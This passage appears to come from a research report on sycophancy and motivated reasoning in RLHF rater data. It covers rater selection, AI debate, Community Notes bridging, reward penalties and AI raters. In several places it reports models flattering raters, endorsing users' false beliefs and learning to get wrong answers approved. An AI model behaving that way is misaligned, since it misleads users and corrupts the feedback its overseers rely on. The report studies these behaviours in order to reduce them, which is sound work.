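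Balanced crowds of 26 drawn only from the more knowledgeable or more analytic half of raters did not agree with the fact-checkers significantly more than ordinary balanced crowds did, because averaging had already removed much of the weaker raters' random error. But selecting raters this way roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. This matters for preference data because often only one person rates each pair.

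Some skills need specific training. Resnick and colleagues describe research in which journalists checked an article by looking up its author and source elsewhere, while students and even history professors relied more on the article itself. Two 75-minute training sessions improved students' search habits. Specialists may also notice agreement that lay raters overlook, and raters cannot penalise unwarranted agreement they do not notice. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, a majority of lay raters detected only 60% of the cases in which two trained annotators both judged that the reply endorsed what the user had said. The lay raters rarely reported endorsement where the annotators saw none.

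A developer could test whether expertise reduces bias by giving experts from both political camps the same mirrored items as lay raters. If the experts are more accurate overall but show the same gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results, the developer still needs to balance the expert pool politically.

### Giving raters opposing arguments

A rater reading a persuasive answer has nobody to point out its flaws. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before a person decides. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent.

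In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19. They selected 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Participants first judged a claim true or false. They then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o that debated each other or consulted a single copy that argued for one side, which was the wrong side half the time. After three rounds they judged the claim again.

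| Participants | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After a debate, mainstream participants were 15.2 percentage points more accurate than after talking to a single adviser. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The difference arose because a single adviser misled mainstream participants more. When they began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% still gave the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person, the difference between the groups was not significant either.

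The experiment is a weaker test of motivated reasoning than its subject suggests. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream participants at the start, so their general views can't have distorted their judgements of these claims much. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks, which a sceptic can easily accept. Rahman and colleagues grouped people by their views on the pandemic and did not report separate results for claims that suited each group.

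A later experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), included more people who were wrong at the start. It used little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half held a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference, and discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not raise accuracy further. The result shows that debate can correct false beliefs. It doesn't show that debate can correct beliefs people want to keep, because few people have a political stake in topics like supersonic aircraft.

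Debates can introduce biases of their own. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when debaters take turns, the second to speak has a marked advantage, and that models prefer to defend positions that suit the judge's persona. Carro and colleagues therefore had both sides write at the same time, used each debate in both orders and hid participants' beliefs from the debaters. A developer should likewise hide raters' politics from the debaters, who may otherwise learn to flatter the raters.

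Debate is also slow. A session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, roughly 18 times as long as rating a headline in Allen and colleagues' study. A developer could reserve debate for disputed factual prompts. Replacing the human judges with AI models would be cheaper but may not work as well. In Carro's experiments, debate improved some models' judgements, made others worse and left most about the same.

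### What developers disclose about their raters

Choosing a balanced pool requires knowing raters' politics, and outsiders have little information about that. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report that in earlier projects about half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and many were aged 25 to 34, while Anthropic's were largely white. These details don't include the workers' politics. American party labels would also be a poor description of the loyalties of a worker in Manila, though such a worker may be less partisan about American questions.

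According to the same account, OpenAI favoured raters who agreed with one another, and its raters agreed 76% of the time. Anthropic looked for good writers, believing they would also judge answers well, and its raters agreed 63% of the time. Selecting for agreement can remove careless raters, but in a pool that already leans one way, it can also remove raters with minority views and make the lean stronger.

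Meta has published much more about Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the raters' countries and hourly pay, which ranged from $28 to $90 depending on country and education. It reports that all the raters went through training and attention tests, and that people checked the explanations they wrote for their choices. Meta also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. It did not balance them by politics, and a pool can match the population on all three traits and still lean heavily to one side politically.

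## Combining the ratings and correcting the reward

Even a carefully run project will collect some motivated ratings. The developer can limit their influence by changing how it combines the ratings or by correcting the resulting reward. The best-studied method for combining judgements from hostile groups comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X that began as Twitter's Birdwatch.

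### How bridging works

Birdwatch originally published a note when at least 84% of the users who rated it found it helpful. Because users mostly approved of notes from their own party, a party whose members turned out in large numbers could decide what appeared. In February 2022 Twitter switched to bridging, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind it:

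predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The general mean is μ, and the rater term i_u measures how generous user u is. The rater factor f_u and the item factor f_n place user u and note n on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when the user and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The item term i_n is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity do not explain. The system scores notes by i_n and publishes those that reach 0.40.

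A computer adjusts all the terms until the predictions come close to the recorded ratings. Users who rate alike end up with similar factors, so the system doesn't need data on anyone's politics. The fitting procedure penalises large terms, and the penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on the factors. A note therefore gets a high i_n only if users with different viewpoints like it. Otherwise the factors can account for its popularity with a smaller penalty.

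The same method could rank chatbot answers. Suppose 70% of raters belong to a camp with a factor of +1 and 30% to a camp with a factor of −1, and leave out μ and i_u. If 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one like an answer, then i + f = 0.9 and i − f = 0.1, which gives i = 0.5 and f = 0.4. The table compares this answer with two others:

| Answer | Liked by the larger camp | Liked by the smaller camp | Average approval | Item term |
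|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the larger camp | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.50 |
| Fairly popular with both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Repeats a myth that both believe | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

The first answer beats the second by average approval, and bridging reverses the order.

The reversal depends on where zero falls on the viewpoint scale. If the two camps had factors of +0.6 and −1.4, the model would predict the same ratings, but the first two item terms would be 0.66 and 0.60, the same as average approval. Only the penalties determine which of these solutions the model reaches, and they don't necessarily put zero halfway between the camps. A developer who knows each rater's camp can avoid the problem by averaging within each camp and then weighting the camps equally.

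Bridging also needs several people to rate the same answer and each person to rate many answers. Wojcik and colleagues used only notes with at least five ratings and users who had given at least ten. Preference data often have a single rater per pair. When that rater also wrote the prompt, bridging has no ratings from another camp to use.

### Results on Community Notes

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested bridging in surveys of Twitter users. Each respondent saw a potentially misleading tweet, with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, while people who saw a note chosen by the old voting rule were 22% less likely. Democrats found the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points more.

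The researchers used this survey to choose among several methods, so the chosen method's advantage may be partly due to chance. In a second survey in April 2022, bridging notes reduced agreement by about 26%. That survey also included notes that scored below the threshold for publication, so the two figures are hard to compare.

Bridging may also have changed how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Users' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two groups, even among users active in both periods. A score for how neatly users split into opposing sides fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions between users rose from 32% to 39%.

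One possible reason is that a banner told users that majorities would no longer decide, so voting for one's own side achieved less. Other platform changes at the time could also have contributed. Independent evaluators rated 80 notes from the later period higher than 80 from the earlier one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate, at least on one charged subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Because such a check covers only notes that won approval, it cannot show how many accurate notes failed to win it.

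### Shared falsehoods and one-sided truths

Bridging rewards agreement between camps, even when they agree on something false. In the table, the myth that both camps believe has the highest item term. An example of such a myth might be the claim that the sun looks yellow from space, one of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers found hard to judge.

Bridging can also reject a true answer that only one camp accepts. Suppose 90% of one camp and 10% of the other like an answer that corrects the claim that climate change is a hoax, while 60% of both camps like a vague reply about the complexity of the climate. If the first camp is much larger, average approval would reward the correction, but bridging would reward the vague reply. A developer who bridged ratings on such questions could end up with an evasive chatbot.

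Community Notes shows signs of this second failure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the system's viewpoint scale with data on ideology from 13 countries. They found that accurate notes on more polarising subjects were less likely to earn "helpful" status, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years.

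Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) give publication rates by subject in *Two Fault Lines*, using a later and larger set of 2.3 million notes. X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 8.7% about the climate and 6.7% about immigration. They did not check whether the unpublished notes were true, so bad notes could account for some of the difference.

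Andreou and Sirivianos also found that users disagree on more than one dimension. Adding a second factor to the model reduced its errors in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, and adding a third brought almost no further improvement. The first factor follows left–right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine have the most extreme values on it.

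X's model has only one factor, so it cannot represent this second division separately. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided users politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided users least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But developers who balance or bridge a rater pool by party alone could have a similar problem, since liberals and conservatives who share a distrust of health agencies could reject the same true answer about vaccines.

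### Training models on bridged ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using such ratings to train models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note. The developer would calculate the item term from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward, so a note that one camp liked and the other disliked would earn a low reward.

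Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or settle into a bland style that offends nobody. The first risk is credible because, in experiments by Wen and colleagues, ordinary RLHF made models better at getting wrong answers approved. The vague reply about the climate is an example of the second. Li and colleagues suggest letting AI systems debate a note's merits in front of the raters to help them catch errors. They also suggest rewarding notes that try something new, to discourage blandness.

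A language model can win approval from both camps without such training. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had a language model search for evidence and write 1,614 notes, which X's users rated for helpfulness under the normal rules. The users could see that an AI had written the notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral users rated them about 0.10 higher than human-written ones, and left-leaning users favored them by a similar amount. Right-leaning users rated them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker did not measure the notes' accuracy.

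X now writes some Community Notes with a model trained on its users' ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program, report that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown to the public in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data to write what people are likely to find helpful. Their paper describes the training only in general terms, so it is unclear how closely it follows the proposal by Li and colleagues. Miller and colleagues judge the notes by users' ratings, so their evaluation cannot detect a falsehood that both camps like.

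The rules for AI writers could also steer them away from disputed subjects. X limits how many notes each writer can submit per day based on its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that users accept minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The company's own writer also uses a separate model to skip posts that are unlikely to receive a published note. Under these incentives, a writer does best by correcting scams and avoiding immigration, though Miller and colleagues report that AI notes cover a broad range of topics.

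### A penalty for agreement

Bridging cannot repair a reward model that already favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that a developer can apply to the reward itself:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y)

A(y) is again 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The penalty λ applies only to prompts that convey a false belief. The aim is to find the smallest λ that stops training from making endorsement more common than in the starting model.

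Endorsement rises when M₁, the average of the weight e^(βr) over endorsing answers, is greater than M₀, the same average over correcting ones. The penalty multiplies every endorsing answer's weight by e^(−βλ). Endorsement therefore stays level when

M₁ × e^(−βλ) = M₀, which gives λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

If M₁ is already below M₀, training reduces endorsement anyway and λ is zero.

In the earlier example, the starting model endorses the climate-hoax claim 20% of the time, and endorsing answers have a reward 0.5 higher than corrections. M₁ / M₀ is then e^(0.5β), so λ is 0.5 for any β. At β = 5, endorsement would rise to 75% without the penalty but stays at 20% with it.

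When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty λ depends on the pressure β. In the example where endorsing answers get a reward of 1, most corrections get 0, and a few excellent corrections get 3, λ is 0.33 at β = 1. It falls to zero at β = 2 because the excellent corrections then reduce endorsement without a penalty.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction is the smallest possible, meaning that of all the models that meet the condition, the corrected reward produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty treats all endorsing answers alike, so it leaves their probabilities relative to one another unchanged. The relative probabilities of answers that correct the person also stay the same, so if training taught the model to correct people politely and clearly, it still does.

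Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps endorsement from rising on average but could let it rise on some of them. Either version only prevents an increase over the starting model. Yang and colleagues found that much of a model's sycophancy can come from fine-tuning on example answers. This penalty would leave that sycophancy in place, and a developer who wanted to reduce it would need a larger penalty.

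Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty. They detected agreement with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, and subtracted its signal from the reward. When they used the corrected reward to pick the best of several answers, the results were less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own formula, and they leave open whether the smallest penalty keeps more of the benefits of RLHF in practice than a cruder one.

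The correction depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only through its choice of facts. Suppose the detector misses one endorsing answer in ten. In the 20% example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 5, endorsement would rise to about 35%. More than half of the endorsing answers would be of the kind the detector misses, so training would have taught the model to agree more subtly.

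The developer must also decide which prompts contain a false belief. If it treats a true belief as false, the penalty discourages the model from confirming the truth. And if the people who label the beliefs for the developer lean towards one party, their own motivated reasoning biases the reward again.

### Giving less weight to biased choices

Another correction acts earlier, while the reward model is still learning from raters' choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own weight, w:

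P(A preferred to B) = σ(w × (r(A) − r(B))), where w = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets where the weight starts to fall and k sets how steeply. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 has a weight of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 has a weight of 0.02, so the reward model learns almost nothing from it. (Horter and colleagues call the weight β, but it has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.)

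The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. A rater who avoids the mistake a question tends to cause therefore keeps nearly full weight, so the developer does not have to discard every difficult question.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice items that psychologists' work on cognitive biases had inspired. A typical puzzle describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. The researchers turned each item into a pair of one correct and one biased answer, simulated raters who often chose the biased one, and trained a small model on the results:

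| Biased choices for each correct choice | Correct answers with equal weights | Correct answers with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model was right 42.4% of the time before training. With adjusted weights, it improved even when biased choices outnumbered correct ones five to one.

The improvement depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with equal weights for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four on which it did little better than guess. The method also relied on 20 labelled examples of each bias, which the researchers used to correct cases where the judge was consistently wrong.

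These results may not carry over to politics. Every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so identifying the biased answer also identified the correct one. In politics, the answer a rater finds congenial may well be correct, and a conservative who rejects a false claim that suits liberals has not made a mistake. The judge would have to either infer the rater's motive from a single choice or determine which answer is true, in which case the developer could use that information directly. A judge with political leanings might also discount one side's ratings more than the other's. Horter and colleagues did not test partisan raters, and they acknowledge that letting a model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism.

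### AI raters

A developer can also replace human raters with a language model that follows written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Unlike a person, the model doesn't risk offending friends by choosing an answer that favors the other party. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this kind of feedback because it traces sycophancy to people's preferences. The feedback would help less if language models had learned partisan reasoning from text written by partisans.

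Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested ten models for motivated reasoning by repeating four experiments originally run with 8,558 people. In one, participants read about an American energy law, and some expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards, which moved their opinions towards the party line. The models received the same information and questions, and in most tests they were not assigned an identity.

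The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. The researchers ranked the versions of each experiment separately for models and for people, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. The highest correlation was 0.53 and most were below 0.3. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model gave too few usable answers to analyse.

This is mildly reassuring, but a model without a party has no side to defend. It does not make the models good judges, because their ratings of argument strength also matched people's poorly and sometimes did not fit the models' own opinions of the policy.

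Assigning a model an identity seems to change the result. Pate and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political affiliation, and Cho and colleagues gave them occupations and goals. In both, the personas biased the models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. A developer who asks an AI rater to judge "as a conservative" or "as a liberal", perhaps to imitate a diverse pool of raters, may therefore reproduce the bias they hoped to avoid.

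AI raters can also react to political cues without being given a persona. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. They showed each statement without a party name and then with the name of each of four parties. Adding the Green Party's name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely.

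Human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to these two parties, but the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right parties. Those models are now old, and the shifts look more like prior belief than party loyalty, because the Greens usually do favour immigration more than the Freedom Party does. But an AI rater that relies on such associations when checking facts could mark the same claim true when it comes from one party and false when it comes from another.

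AI raters inherit some human bias, mostly as associations in their training text. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI raters can also favour flattery more than people do. A single AI rater may repeat the same error on every similar pair of responses, whereas the errors of a mixed group of people partly cancel out.

Written principles that tell an AI rater to ignore who is asking might help, though neither Pate and colleagues nor Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested that. A surer precaution is to delete party names and the user's stated opinion before the rater checks an answer's accuracy. The developer can then swap the user's identity in a sample of prompts to see whether the rater's verdicts change.
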